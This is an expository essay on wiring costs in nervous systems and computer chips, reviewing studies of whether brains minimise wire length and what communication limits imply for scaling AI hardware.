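# Wiring costs in brains and chips, and what they imply for scaling AI systems

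## Why moving information has a cost

Wiring cost is the length and volume of the connections between a system's parts, and the energy and time that signals need to travel along them. Brains and computers both have wiring costs because they consist of a very large number of small components that do little alone, and signals have to cross space to get from one component to another. Neuroscientists study wiring cost because it may explain how nervous systems are laid out. For circuit designers it is a practical problem, since wires use area, power and time that the rest of the chip also needs. It has also become a concern in AI, because the largest models run on many chips that have to exchange data continually.

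### Neurons and their connections

A neuron is a cell that sends electrical signals. Its dendrites branch out from the cell body and collect signals from other neurons. Its axon, usually a single long fibre, carries the neuron's own signal away. Axons range in length from a fraction of a centimetre to more than a metre, according to Kelly, in *Neurons and Glia*. The signal, called a nerve impulse or action potential, is a swing in the voltage across the cell's membrane from about −65 millivolts to a positive value and back, which travels down the axon.

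At the far end of the axon, the impulse reaches a synapse, the junction with the next cell. Most synapses are chemical. The impulse cannot cross the gap of 15 to 40 nanometres between the two cells, so the end of the axon releases a chemical that acts on the next cell. The strength of this effect varies between synapses and changes with experience, and neuroscientists generally think that the brain stores what it learns in these changes. According to the University of Oregon's *Cells of the Nervous System*, an adult human brain has close to 86 billion neurons.

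Many axons are wrapped in myelin, a fatty sheath that greatly speeds up the impulse. Brain tissue rich in these axons looks pale, so it is called white matter, and it consists mostly of long-distance cabling. Gray matter contains the cell bodies, dendrites and synapses, along with short local axons, most of which have no myelin.

### Chips and artificial neural networks

A transistor is a switch that lets one electrical signal turn another on or off. A handful of transistors make a logic gate, a circuit that applies a simple rule to its inputs. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. A chip is a flat piece of silicon with transistors on its surface and layers of metal wire above them. Engineers call both these wires and the links between chips interconnect.

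An accelerator is a chip, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU) or Google's tensor processing unit (TPU), that suits the arithmetic of neural networks. Nvidia's H100, a widely used GPU from 2022, has about 80 billion transistors. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) works out an area of some 10,000 square nanometres for each, so neighbouring transistors sit about 100 nanometres apart. (That the number comes so near to the number of neurons in a brain is a coincidence. A transistor is a far simpler thing than a neuron.)

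The vocabulary of artificial neural networks comes from the brain, but their units are only numbers. To compute a unit's value, the chip multiplies the value of each unit in the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sum. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same from one input to the next. The units' values for a particular input are called activations. A layer with 10,000 input values and 10,000 output values has 100 million weights, and for each input to the network, the chip does one multiplication and one addition per weight.

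An accelerator can keep these weights in a small amount of fast memory on the chip or in a much larger amount on separate memory chips beside it. In the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, the weights alone take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, according to Patel and Singh (2026) in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*. The largest models far exceed the memory of any single accelerator, so operators have to divide them among several.

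A connection in an artificial network is a weight stored in memory, so it has no physical length. Its cost comes from moving the weight from memory to the circuits that do the multiplying, and from moving activations between chips. In a brain, the synapse stays in place and only the impulse moves. Comparing the two therefore means comparing axons with traffic between memory, arithmetic circuits and other chips, which are similar only in some respects.

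### Four costs that do not move together

Length is the easiest of the four forms to measure, and researchers often use it as a stand-in for the rest. This is reasonable because the others rise with length. If thickness stays the same, a wire twice as long fills twice the volume and uses about twice the energy. Each impulse in an axon lets in sodium ions that the cell has to pump out again, and a longer axon has more membrane for them to enter through. On a chip, changing a wire's voltage means charging or discharging the whole wire. Delay, which engineers call latency, also rises with length, since it is distance divided by speed.

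But axons vary in thickness. In an axon without myelin, the speed of the impulse grows only as the square root of the diameter. Doubling the speed therefore takes an axon four times as thick and, with all else unchanged, about four times the energy, according to Karbowski (2014) in *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design*. The thicker axon also fills sixteen times the volume of a thinner one of the same length. With myelin, speed rises in direct proportion to diameter, so doubling the speed takes only four times the volume. Axons in the central nervous system differ more than 100-fold in diameter, and so 10,000-fold in cross-section, according to *Myelinated axon physiology and regulation of neural circuit function*.

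An extreme case is the squid's giant axon, in which a single impulse consumes orders of magnitude more energy than one in a mammal's cortical neuron. *Information and Efficiency in the Nervous System* attributes the extra energy use to the axon's speed. Speed does not necessarily explain every thick axon, though. *The effect of cell size and channel density on neuronal information encoding* cites a survey of 16 nerve tracts in five species in which conduction speed could not account for the variation in diameter. The rate at which an axon has to deliver information may explain it better.

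Thickening every wire at once can even defeat its own purpose. Wen and Chklovskii (2005), in *Segregation of the Brain into Gray and White Matter*, write the mean delay in a local network of neurons as

t = ℓ / (β × d^θ)

where ℓ is the mean path length between two connected neurons, d is the diameter of the wires, β is a constant, and θ is a power between 0 and 1, which theory puts at about 1/2. If the wires are very thin, the synapses and other non-wire parts fill most of the space. Making the wires a little thicker then hardly changes ℓ, and the delay falls. If the wires are already thick, they determine the size of the whole network. Thickening them pushes the neurons apart, ℓ grows in proportion to d, and the delay rises as d^(1−θ). Somewhere between the two lies a diameter at which delay is smallest. Wen and Chklovskii find that it is of the same order as the size of a synapse, which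 agrees with what anatomists observe.

Saving wire can also increase delay even when the axon's thickness stays the same. Suppose an axon has to reach two synapses, each 10 micrometres from the cell body and 2 micrometres from each other. Two direct branches need 20 micrometres of wire. A single branch that runs to one synapse and on to the other needs only 12, but the second synapse is then 12 micrometres from the cell body along the wire instead of 10. *Neocortical Axon Arbors Trade-off Material and Conduction Delay Conservation* argues that the same conflict arises in any branching axon, because saving wire on a direct connection means routing it through another point, which can never make the path shorter. Real axons seem to be a compromise. *Communication and wiring in the cortical connectome* reports that when Budd and colleagues compared 19 reconstructed cortical axons with computer-optimised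 artificial ones, the real axons used roughly 10 to 20% more wire than the minimum and had substantially shorter paths as a result.

### How wire length grows with the number of units

Whatever the wires are made of, long-range connections need more wire as a system grows. If N units sit one spacing apart on a flat square grid, the grid is N^(1/2) spacings wide. Two random points in a square are on average 0.52 of a side apart (MathWorld's *Square Line Picking* gives 0.5214), so if each unit connects to partners chosen at random, the mean wire is about 0.52 × N^(1/2) spacings long. In a cube, the side is N^(1/3) spacings and the constant is 0.66, so the mean wire is about 0.66 × N^(1/3) spacings long. If each unit connects only to its nearest neighbors, the mean wire is one spacing long for any N.

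| Number of units | Random partners, flat grid | Random partners, cube | Neighbours only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 thousand | 52 spacings | 14 spacings | 1 spacing |
| 1 million | 521 spacings | 66 spacings | 1 spacing |
| 1 billion | about 16,500 spacings | 662 spacings | 1 spacing |

The third dimension helps a great deal but does not remove the growth. Brains use it more fully than chips, whose transistors lie mostly in one plane.

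If every unit needs a link to every other, the average wire must get longer as units are added, however they are arranged. Vitanyi (1987) proved this in *Locality, Communication, and Interconnect Length in Multicomputers*. The tightest packing of N units of unit volume is a ball with a radius R of about 0.62 × N^(1/3). A ball of half that radius around any unit has an eighth of the volume, so it holds at most an eighth of the units. At least seven eighths of all units are therefore farther away than R/2, and the mean wire length is at least 7R/16, or about 0.27 × N^(1/3). The proof assumes that wires take up no space and can pass through anything, so it covers optical links and lasers as well as copper. The bound also implies a minimum delay, because no signal travels faster than light. It does not apply to networks such as the ring, where each unit has only two neighbours and wires can stay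 the same length as the network grows.

Real wires have volume, which makes the growth steeper. If each unit in a cube of side L connects to a fixed number of randomly chosen partners, the total volume of wire is proportional to N × L. Once wire fills most of the space, L³ is also proportional to N × L, so L grows as N^(1/2) instead of N^(1/3). On a flat surface, L grows as N instead of N^(1/2). These results match the general layout bounds that *Fine-Grained Computation in 3-Space* (2024) quotes for networks with few links per unit. The exponents 1/2 and 1/3 in the simple example describe the favourable case, in which wires are thin compared with the units they join.

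The arithmetic rules out random or all-to-all wiring in real systems. If the 80 billion transistors of an H100 were connected to random partners, the average wire would be about 15 millimetres long. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* puts the interconnect in recent chips at around 240 nanometres per transistor, about 60,000 times less.

Wen and Chklovskii estimated that about 10,000 neurons in the brain could lie close enough for any pair to form a synapse while the mean delay stayed near a millisecond. That is roughly the number in a cortical column, a small vertical unit of the cortex. Wiring all 10 billion or so neurons of the human neocortex this way would cause delays of several seconds. If each neuron instead has dense local connections and sends one myelinated axon to a distant group, the long-distance delay is about 20 milliseconds. These are all order-of-magnitude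 estimates.

Brains and chips both use mostly short connections and a limited number of long ones. Rent's rule, an empirical regularity that engineers found in computer circuits, describes how many long connections a circuit needs as it grows.

### Two questions about AI

Engineers usually measure an accelerator's speed in FLOP/s, the number of floating-point arithmetic operations it can perform per second. This number determines how fast an AI system runs only if the bottleneck is arithmetic rather than communication. Otherwise, a chip with twice the FLOP/s will spend more of its time idle until data arrives.

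Several recent reviews identify communication as the main limit on AI hardware performance. Patel and Singh call memory the decisive constraint on language models. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) goes further and describes current accelerators, which emphasize high FLOP/s, as a mismatch for generating text. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) extends the point to training. The main limit probably differs between tasks, though. Patel and Singh class reading a prompt, unlike writing a reply, as limited by arithmetic.

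The other question is how much computing power would match a human brain. AI forecasters have long asked this, and they have mostly given their estimates in FLOP/s. These estimates count what happens at the synapses but not the work of getting signals to them. Grace (2015), in *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity*, proposed measuring communication instead, in traversed edges per second (TEPS), the rate at which a computer can follow the links of a large graph. She chose this measure because communication often limits big computers and plausibly limits the brain too, given how much of its resources the brain devotes to it.

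The second half of that reason is weaker. A brain could devote much of its resources to wiring because communication is what limits it, in which case an estimate in FLOP/s leaves out something essential. Or its particular way of computing could happen to need many connections that a machine with the same abilities might do without, in which case a count of the brain's signals could overstate what the machine needs.

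## Do nervous systems keep their wiring as short as possible?

*Surface optimization governs the local design of physical networks* (Meng, Piazza and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea that nervous systems save wire to 1899, when the anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal proposed that laws conserving "wire" explain the design of neurons. In its strict form, the idea is that no other arrangement of a nervous system would use less wire. Testing it requires a map of the nervous system's connections, called a connectome, and the position of every part. Neuroscientists now have both for a worm and a fly and, more coarsely, for the brains of monkeys and humans. Real wiring is much shorter than it would be by chance, but usually not as short as it could be.

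### Moving the parts or changing the connections

The total length of wire in a network is

L = Σ A_ij × d_ij

where the sum runs over all pairs of parts, d_ij is the distance between parts i and j, and A_ij is 1 if a connection joins them and 0 if not. (Some researchers replace the 1 with the strength of the connection.) There are two ways to look for a smaller L. One is to keep the connections and move the parts, a problem that chip designers call component placement. The other is to leave the parts where they are and change the connections.

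If we move the parts of a nervous system but keep their connections, each part still gets the same signals from the same partners, apart from differences in delay. We can therefore fairly compare a shorter layout with the animal's own. Changing the connections produces a different network, which may be of no use to the animal. Any brain could save wire by connecting only neighbours, so a test that changes the connections is informative only if it also measures what the network loses.

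Wiring would be shortest if every part were in the same spot. Researchers rule this out by allowing parts only to swap positions, by fixing some parts in place, or by adding a term that pushes parts away from each other. With swaps, n parts have n! possible layouts. A computer can check all of the roughly 40 million layouts for 11 parts, but not the roughly 10^148 layouts for 95 parts. No known method solves every case efficiently. The problem is NP-hard, meaning that such a method would also efficiently solve many other problems for which no efficient method is known.

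For large networks, researchers can search only a small fraction of the possible layouts. Kaiser and Hilgetag (2006), in *Nonoptimal Component Placement, but Short Processing Paths, due to Long-Distance Projections*, used simulated annealing. At each step, their program picked three parts at random, moved each into the place of another and recomputed the total wiring length. Early in a run it also kept some changes that made the wiring longer, to avoid getting stuck in a layout that no small change could improve. Later it increasingly favoured changes that saved wire. They ran the program 50 times on each network and took the shortest result. Such a search can prove that a layout is not optimal by finding a shorter one, but failing to find one does not prove that the layout is optimal. The true possible saving may also be larger than the one the search finds.

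### Layouts that are hard to beat

The clearest evidence for minimal wiring comes from the nematode worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, many of them in clusters called ganglia. Christopher Cherniak treated the ganglia as 11 movable blocks and used a computer to check all 40 million possible arrangements. None needed less wire than the real one to make the worm's thousand or so connections.

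Cherniak, Mokhtarzada and colleagues (2002), in *Global Optimization of Cerebral Cortex Layout*, extended the method to the cortex of macaques and cats. Anatomists know fairly well which areas of the cortex connect to which, but mostly not how long the fibres are. Cherniak and colleagues therefore counted the connections between areas that do not touch, and looked for layouts with fewer of them. For 17 visual areas of the macaque, fewer than one in a million alternative layouts did better than the real one. For 20 areas of the cat, 3 out of a billion random layouts did better, and for 25 areas, none did. They base their claim that the cortex is laid out to a "best-in-a-billion" level on these results. For 39 areas of the cat, they drew three further samples of 100 billion layouts each and again found none better.

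The count of non-touching pairs is a doubtful substitute for wiring length. Cherniak and colleagues compared the two measures in 100,000 random layouts of the worm's ganglia, and the count accounted for only about 5% of the variation in length. The few layouts with the best counts also had very short wiring, and the argument about the cortex depends on the same being true there.

They also applied the count to a standard test chip that design software had laid out to minimise wire length. For the chip's 15 central blocks, about 1.5 in 1,000 alternative layouts did better, so the chip ranked well below the cortex. This does not show that evolution is better at placement than chip designers are, because the software had minimised length rather than the count and had optimised all 49 blocks together.

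That second point matters for the cortex too, because the best layout for a whole system is not always the best for each part. Suppose three components stand in a row beside a wall. Components 1 and 2 each have a wire to the wall, and another wire joins 2 to 3. Placing them in the order 1, 2, 3 from the wall outward uses 4 units of wire, the minimum. But components 2 and 3 alone would need only 2 units of wire, instead of 3, if they were nearest the wall. Cherniak and colleagues propose a general "Size Law" that the smaller the part of an optimal system, the worse its layout will tend to rank among the alternatives. The worm's ganglia fit this. For a subset of four, 8.33% of the alternatives beat the real layout, and the share fell steadily to zero as the subset grew to all 11. The cat and macaque areas showed the same trend, with one or two exceptions in each series.

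Placing individual neurons is a harder test than placing ganglia. Chen, Hall and Chklovskii (2006), in *Wiring optimization can relate neuronal structure and function*, computed the best positions for 279 of the worm's neurons. Most neurons lay close to their computed positions, but some lay far away. Chen and colleagues suggest that these exceptions relate to how axons find their way during growth and to the special role of command neurons.

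In larger brains, a model that only pulls neurons towards their partners puts several of them in the same place, so it must also reserve space for each neuron. With that addition, minimal wiring can explain the arrangement of neurons in the lamina cartridge, a small module in the fruit fly's visual system.

Raj and Chen (2011), in *The Wiring Economy Principle*, used diffusion MRI, a brain scan that traces bundles of fibres, to estimate the strength of the connections between 90 regions of the human brain in 14 volunteers. They placed the regions at random on a sphere, with the deep regions on a smaller sphere inside it. A program then moved the regions to reduce the wiring, while a repulsive term kept them apart. Whatever the starting positions, the regions settled into an arrangement that resembled a brain. The lobes were in the right places relative to each other, although there were significant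 differences within them. The resemblance disappeared when Raj and Chen rewired 5% of the connections at random before running the program.

The experiment cannot settle whether the brain's connections determine its anatomy, as the paper concludes, or its anatomy determines the connections. If regions tend to connect to others nearby, a list of connections also shows roughly which regions are close together, so any method that pulls connected regions towards each other will produce a layout similar to the real one. That resemblance is also little evidence of how much wire a different layout could save.

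### How much wire a better layout would save

Kaiser and Hilgetag measured how much wire a different layout could save. For the worm's global network of 277 neurons and 2,105 connections, their program found a layout with 48% less wire. It found one with 49% less for the 131 neurons in the ganglia at the front of the worm, and one with 32% less for 95 areas of the macaque cortex and their 2,402 connections.

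The worm results are compatible with Cherniak's because he rearranged whole ganglia, while Kaiser and Hilgetag moved single neurons. The ganglia can be in the best possible order even if moving many neurons to a different ganglion would shorten the wiring.

The explanation for the cortex is that a layout can use less wire than almost all others without being close to the minimum. When Kaiser and Hilgetag tried every possible swap of two areas among the macaque's 95, 29% of the swaps saved wire. Yet every random reshuffling they sampled had at least 14% more wire than the real brain. A random reshuffling moves nearly all the areas at once, and there are so many possible layouts that random samples almost never include the small improvements. The cat's 39 areas have about 2 × 10^46 possible layouts. If only one in a trillion were better than the real one, there would still be about 2 × 10^34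 better layouts, and Cherniak's samples would probably have missed them all. Cherniak and colleagues report that a simple genetic algorithm, which searches by varying and selecting layouts, quickly found better ones.

Their defence is the Size Law, which implies that a subset of 39 of the cat's 57 areas need not be optimal even if the whole is. The argument is logically sound, and hard to refute while the maps are incomplete. But in the macaque, the possible saving in wiring grew with the size of the network. Kaiser and Hilgetag found no better layout for 11 prefrontal areas, but they found layouts that saved 10% for 18 prefrontal areas and 32% for all 95 areas. They suggest that the small sets look optimal because most of their connections are local, and that the long connections are included only when the rest of the cortex is.

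Some of the 32% saving is unrealistic, because cortical areas differ greatly in size. The macaque's primary visual area covers about 1,200 square millimetres and the lateral intraparietal area about 50, so swapping the two would push many other areas out of place. When Kaiser and Hilgetag allowed swaps only between areas within 5% of each other in size, the saving fell to 12.5%.

The same restriction makes an even bigger difference in humans. Hayward, Huo and colleagues (2023), in *Nonoptimal component placement of the human connectome supports variable brain dynamics*, analysed brain scans of 280 people aged 22 to 30, dividing each brain into 82 regions with about 1,000 connections. Swapping regions freely shortened the wiring of every brain, by 21.6% on average. When the swapped regions had to be within 5% of each other in volume, the wiring still got shorter in every brain, but by only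 3.4% on average.

Neither number is a good estimate of the waste in a human brain. The 21.6% is probably too high, because free swaps don't account for the space that regions take up. The 3.4% may be too low, because swapping only regions of nearly equal size rules out most rearrangements, including many that a growing brain could perhaps achieve by shifting several regions a little. In the macaque, only 4% of all swaps met the size condition. Still, the two numbers show that the strict claim is false for these maps, and that the size of the error depends heavily on which rearrangements count as possible.

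### What to count as the cost

So far we have measured the cost of a connection by its length, but the true cost might rise faster than length. Speed in a myelinated axon is proportional to diameter, so a signal that has to cover twice the distance in the same time needs an axon twice as long and twice as thick, which takes up eight times the volume. Some researchers use the square of the length instead, which also makes the minimum-cost layout easy to compute exactly, because each movable neuron then belongs at the average position of its partners.

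The best position for a neuron can change a lot depending on whether wiring cost is proportional to length or to length squared. For example, a neuron might have three partners in a worm's head and one in its tail, 1 millimetre away. If cost is proportional to length, the best place for the neuron is in the head beside the three, since every step towards the tail lengthens three wires and shortens one. If cost is proportional to length squared, the best place is a quarter of the way from the head to the tail.

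Gushchin and Tang (2015), in *Total Wiring Length Minimization of C. elegans Neural Network*, looked for the layout of the worm's neurons that would minimise its total wiring, measured by either length or length squared. They kept the sensory and motor neurons in place, because these have to be near sense organs and muscles, and let the 86 interneurons, which connect other neurons, move freely. The best layout cut the total by 35% when they minimised length and by 64% when they minimised length squared.

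These percentages are not directly comparable, because making every wire 35% shorter would cut the sum of squared lengths by 58%. A fairer comparison uses random placement as a baseline. With length as the cost function, Gushchin and Tang's totals are 955 millimetres for random positions, 663 for the real worm and 430 for the best layout, so the worm achieves 56% of the possible saving. With length squared, it achieves only 26%. By this measure, the worm seems to economise more on length than on length squared. But Chen and colleagues instead fixed the muscles and sense organs, let all neurons move along the body, and got the best match with length squared. The best-fitting cost function therefore seems to depend on which parts the researcher holds in place.

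The result also depends on whether the map is complete. In Gushchin and Tang's best layout, 50 of the 86 interneurons ended up within 0.1 millimetres of their real positions. Most of the discrepancy came from 15 interneurons in the tail, which the program moved towards the head. When those 15 were fixed in their real positions as well, the possible saving dropped from 35% to 12%. At least two of them are known to double as sensory neurons, and Gushchin and Tang predict that the others also have unidentified sensory or motor functions. If so, the map lacks the connections that keep these neurons in the tail. This guess is reasonable but convenient, because an undiscovered function could explain any misplaced neuron. Counting the synapses in each connection, by contrast, hardly changed the result.

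The same question about cost arises within a single neuron, whose branches have to reach many points. The shortest set of wires joining a set of points is called a Steiner tree. It can save length by adding branching points between the given ones. Exactly three wires meet at each branching point, in one plane and at angles of 120 degrees.

Meng and colleagues tested these rules on three-dimensional reconstructions of human and fruit fly neurons, blood vessels, trees, corals and the small plant *Arabidopsis*. None of the six followed the rules closely. In human neurons, 17% of the branching points split into three branches instead of two, which never happens in a Steiner tree. The angles between branches varied widely, with no peak at 120 degrees in any of the networks, and at many branching points the branches did not lie in one plane.

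They explain this by treating a branch as a tube rather than a line, so the material it needs depends on its surface area. They looked for the smooth surface of least area that joins a set of points while keeping at least a given circumference everywhere. This problem is very hard, but it has the same mathematical form as one in string theory, so they could use existing methods. When the tubes are thin compared with the distances between points, the solution approaches a Steiner tree. As the tubes get thicker, the two branching points that connect four ends move closer together. If the ends are the corners of a regular tetrahedron, the two points merge when the circumference reaches about 0.83 times the distance from the tetrahedron's centre to a corner, leaving a single point where one branch splits into three.

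The model also predicts that when a thin branch leaves a thick one and the ratio of their thicknesses is below a threshold, about 0.6 in the simplest case, the thick branch should carry on straight and the thin one should leave at a right angle. Minimising length would instead bend the thick branch towards the thin one. Meng and colleagues found right-angled sprouts in all six kinds of network. They counted 4,003 in the human neurons, of which 3,911 ended in a synapse. A short perpendicular sprout lets a neuron reach a nearby neighbour with little material.

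The surface model corrects the length-only view of how branches join, but it does not support the claim that the whole network is minimal. It covers only the geometry around branching points and does not explain why the real networks were on average 25% longer than the corresponding Steiner trees. Meng and colleagues suggest that functional demands matter more at larger scales. They also note that neurons, unlike blood vessels, need material to fill their branches, although their simulations suggest that a network with minimal surface area also has close to minimal volume.

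Estimates of the excess vary. For neurons from different layers of the cortex, Anton-Sanchez, Bielza and colleagues (2016) found branching patterns that were on average only 1 to 2% shorter than the real ones. In the study described in the previous section, Budd and colleagues found that cortical axons were 10 to 20% above the minimum. The two studies used different cells and optimisation methods, so their figures are not directly comparable. Still, the wiring inside a neuron seems to be closer to its minimum than the placement of neurons in the worm is.

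### Short wires or few steps

If the parts stay in place and only the connections change, the shortest possible network is easy to describe. It connects every pair of neurons closer than some cut-off distance and no pair beyond it, with perhaps a few extra links to hold the network together. Real connectomes have no such cut-off. Ahn, Kim and Jeong, in *Wiring cost in the organization of a biological network*, showed that in the worm, the probability that two neurons are connected falls exponentially with the distance between them:

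p(d) = p₀ × e^(−d/λ)

The probability of a connection falls to 37% of its previous value with each additional distance λ, a pattern neuroscientists call the exponential distance rule. Under this rule, long connections are rare but still occur. In Kaiser and Hilgetag's macaque data, more than 10% of the connections join areas over 40 millimetres apart, in a cortex where the greatest distance between two areas is 69 millimetres.

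A limited supply of wire should, by itself, produce an exponential distribution of connection lengths. Of all the sparse networks with a given number of connections and a given total length, the overwhelming majority approximately follow this distribution, for the same statistical reason that the energies of molecules in a gas do. The exponential rule is therefore evidence that the brain's supply of wire is limited, but not that the brain uses as little wire as possible.

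The rule also leaves something out. It gives two neurons in the same location the same expected number of connections, whereas real neurons differ greatly in how many they have. A model can allow for this by giving each neuron its own parameter a:

p_ij = 1 / (1 + e^(a_i + a_j + d_ij/λ))

The lower a neuron's value of a, the more connections it forms. Without the distance term, the model produces neurons with the right numbers of connections, but far too many of those connections are long. Removing the individual parameters instead keeps the lengths right but leaves no highly connected neurons. Models of the fly, mouse and human connectomes need both the distance term and the individual parameters.

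Long connections reduce the number of steps a signal needs to cross the network. Suppose 1,000 neurons form a ring and each connects to the five nearest on either side. Two random neurons are on average 250 places apart, so a signal needs about 50 steps to get from one to the other. If each neuron instead connects to ten random neurons, the signal needs about three steps, because each step multiplies the number of neurons it can reach by ten.

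Kaiser and Hilgetag looked for this effect in the real networks. They kept every neuron or area in place and replaced all the connections with the same number of new ones, first linking everything together with the least possible wire and then joining the closest remaining pairs. The new networks had up to 90% less wire. Signals also traveled a shorter distance on average, but they had to pass through significantly more intermediate neurons or areas.

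Each intermediate stop slows a signal and makes it less reliable. The signal has to cross a synapse, which adds a delay, and individual synapses fail to release their transmitter 50 to 90% of the time. Noise can also enter at every stop. A long direct axon avoids these problems but uses more wire.

Raj and Chen found the same trade-off in the human brain. Almost none of their random networks used less wire than the real brain, even when they kept its distribution of connection strengths and the total strength at each region. A program that exchanged connections to save wire did find networks that used less, mostly by replacing connections between the two hemispheres with connections to deep regions. These networks had much longer paths, and some split into disconnected pieces. The tracing methods used with diffusion MRI tend to miss long fibres. Raj and Chen doubt that this affects the conclusion,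 but it would make the real brain appear to use less wire than it does.

*Mesoscopic Organization Reveals the Constraints Governing Caenorhabditis elegans Nervous System* likewise concludes that wiring cost alone cannot determine which neurons connect in the worm, and that more efficient communication requires long connections.

Kaiser and Hilgetag also argue that nervous systems are closer to the minimum number of steps than to the minimum length of wire. They put each network on a scale from 0 for the best possible value to 1 for the worst. The real networks were near the middle for wire length and close to 0 for steps. But the step scale is misleading, because its worst case is a network built to have the longest possible paths, and almost any ordinary network does far better. Even networks with purely random connections scored between 0.011 and 0.021, so a score near 0 isn't evidence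 that evolution favored fewer steps. The comparison with the rewired networks is better evidence, because it shows what the brain would lose by saving wire.

Hayward and colleagues propose another benefit of the longer layout. They simulated each person's brain as 82 coupled oscillators, with delays that depended on the distances between regions, and compared the real layout with the shortest one. In the real layout, the regions moved in and out of synchrony more, which some neuroscientists associate with flexible thinking. The shortest layout reduced this variability by about 20% on average, and reduced it in 78% of the subjects. However, the effect varied a great deal between people, and the researchers could fit the model's speed and coupling to brain scans only for the real layout. It is still a hypothesis that brains tolerate longer wiring for this reason.

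### Rewiring a fruit fly's brain

These studies use path length or synchrony as a proxy for what a network can do. Correig-Fraga, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2026) measured performance on actual tasks. In *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system*, they turned the complete connectome of an adult fruit fly, with 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses, into an artificial neural network and trained it to classify images.

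An image goes through a model of the fly's eye, which sets the activity of about 8,000 light-sensitive cells. The activity then spreads through the connectome in three steps. At each step, every neuron adds up its inputs, weighted by the number of synapses in each connection, and applies a simple function to the sum. Finally, the model averages the activity of the Kenyon cells, a group of neurons in the brain's mushroom body, and a single output unit turns the average into a decision. Training can weaken a connection or reverse its sign, but it cannot add a connection or make one stronger than its number of synapses allows.

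Correig-Fraga and colleagues compared the fly's network with four randomised versions. To measure total wiring, they multiplied the straight-line distance between the cell bodies of each pair of connected neurons by the number of synapses between them, then added up the results.

| Network | What is random | Total wiring | Average length | Score on shapes and numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | The targets of every neuron | Much more than the fly | Much longer | Higher than the fly |
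| Connection-pruned | The same, but with connections removed afterwards | Same as the fly | Longer | Higher than the fly |
| Synapse-bin | Which neurons connect, among pairs at similar distances | Same as the fly | Same | Slightly lower than the fly |
| Neuron-bin | The number of synapses each neuron has with its existing partners | About the same as the fly | About the same | Slightly lower than the fly |

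The easiest task was to tell a blue circle from a yellow one, and all five networks got almost every image right. Telling circles from stars was harder, partly because the networks were trained only on shapes in the left half of the visual field and tested only on shapes in the right half. The fly's network was right 64% of the time and the unconstrained network 70%, where guessing would give 50%. The third task was to determine whether an image contained more blue or more yellow dots. The fly's network was right 64% of the time when one colour had 1.5 times as many dots as the other, and 85% when it had five times as many. The networks ranked in the same order of accuracy as they had for shapes.

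Correig-Fraga and colleagues interpret this as support for wiring economy, and write in their abstract that the fly's network is more accurate than the alternatives "at matched wiring cost". But the connection-pruned network has exactly as much wiring as the fly's and scores higher. Its connections are longer on average, so it must also have fewer synapses. The fly's network outperforms the alternatives only if they also have to match its distribution of connection lengths.

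This condition is arguably fair. Correig-Fraga and colleagues point out that long connections use more energy and that a growing brain needs more complicated rules to guide axons to distant targets. The energy argument is weak here because the total length is the same, and a few long wires should need about as much energy as many short ones. The difficulty of growing long axons is a better reason, but avoiding that difficulty is a different principle from saving wire.

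The fly's lead over the other two networks is also uncertain. Each type of randomisation has only one network, so the margins of error do not show how much another network of the same type would differ. On shapes, the neuron-bin network came last, even though it keeps all the fly's partnerships between neurons and changes only the number of synapses in each. If the fly's accuracy came from its precise pattern of partners, this network should have beaten the synapse-bin network, which scrambles that pattern. The paper also describes the pruning as random in one place and as starting with the most costly connections in another.

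The long-range networks probably succeeded partly because of how the model was designed. It allows only three steps from the eye to the decision, which leaves little time for a signal to travel through a series of short connections. In the unconstrained network, nearly all neurons were active by the second step, while activity in the fly's own network spread gradually outwards from the eye. Every connection in the model also takes one step, regardless of its length, so a signal can cross the whole brain as quickly as it reaches a neighbouring cell. In a real fly, the longer connection would take more time or need a thicker axon.

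## How much of the brain's space and energy goes to wiring

An animal gains more from a shorter layout when wire fills a larger share of its brain. In the cortex, wire is the largest component. Chklovskii and Stevens report in *Wiring optimization in the brain* that each cubic millimetre contains about 100,000 neurons, a billion synapses and 4 kilometres of axon, and that axons and dendrites fill about 60% of the space. They also argue that 60% is the best possible share.

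### Why wire might fill three fifths of gray matter

Suppose we add synapses, along with the axons and dendrites they need, to a block of gray matter with a fixed number of neurons. The cell bodies, blood vessels and supporting cells keep their volume, and the existing circuit has to keep working as before, with the same delays.

The added wire makes the block larger, so every existing connection gets longer. A longer axon has to carry signals faster to deliver them on time. In axons without myelin, speed grows as the square root of diameter, so an axon that gets 10% longer has to get 21% thicker, which increases its volume by 61%. Dendrites have to thicken by the same proportion, because signals fade as they spread along a dendrite and the distance they can cover also grows as the square root of its diameter. This thickening makes the block larger again, so the wires have to get even longer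 and thicker.

Let φ be the fraction of the block that consists of wire. Since the volume of everything else is fixed, the block's volume V is proportional to 1/(1 − φ). The volume of wire per synapse grows as the fifth power of the block's width, or V^(5/3). Dividing the total volume of wire, φ × V, by the volume per synapse gives the relative number of synapses per neuron:

θ ∝ φ × (1 − φ)^(2/3)

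The number of synapses the block can hold is largest when wire fills 3/5 of its volume (φ = 3/5). Beyond that point, a block with a larger share of wire has fewer synapses. Chklovskii and Stevens call this the wiring catastrophe.

The value 3/5 comes from the square-root rule and does not depend on how much wire the real cortex contains or how much each synapse needs. If speed grew as the diameter to the power α, the best share of wire would be 3α/(2 + α). For myelinated axons α is 1 and the best share is 100%, so the argument sets no upper limit on wire in white matter.

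The amount of wire per synapse does affect how many synapses will fit. If a worse layout made every connection 10% longer, the maximum number of synapses would fall by 38%, because it also varies inversely with the fifth power of connection length. Short local wiring would therefore benefit the cortex even if the wire material took no resources to make.

Chklovskii, Schikorski and Stevens (2002), in *Wiring Optimization in Cortical Circuits*, tested the prediction on electron microscope images of mouse brains. They classified 4,837 cross-sections of axons, dendrites and other structures, in 12 samples from three regions. Wire filled an average of 58.5% of the samples, with 59% in the visual cortex, 62% in the olfactory cortex and 54% in the hippocampus. The samples contained no cell bodies or blood vessels. With these included, the share lies between 50 and 66%, depending on whether they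 count as wire.

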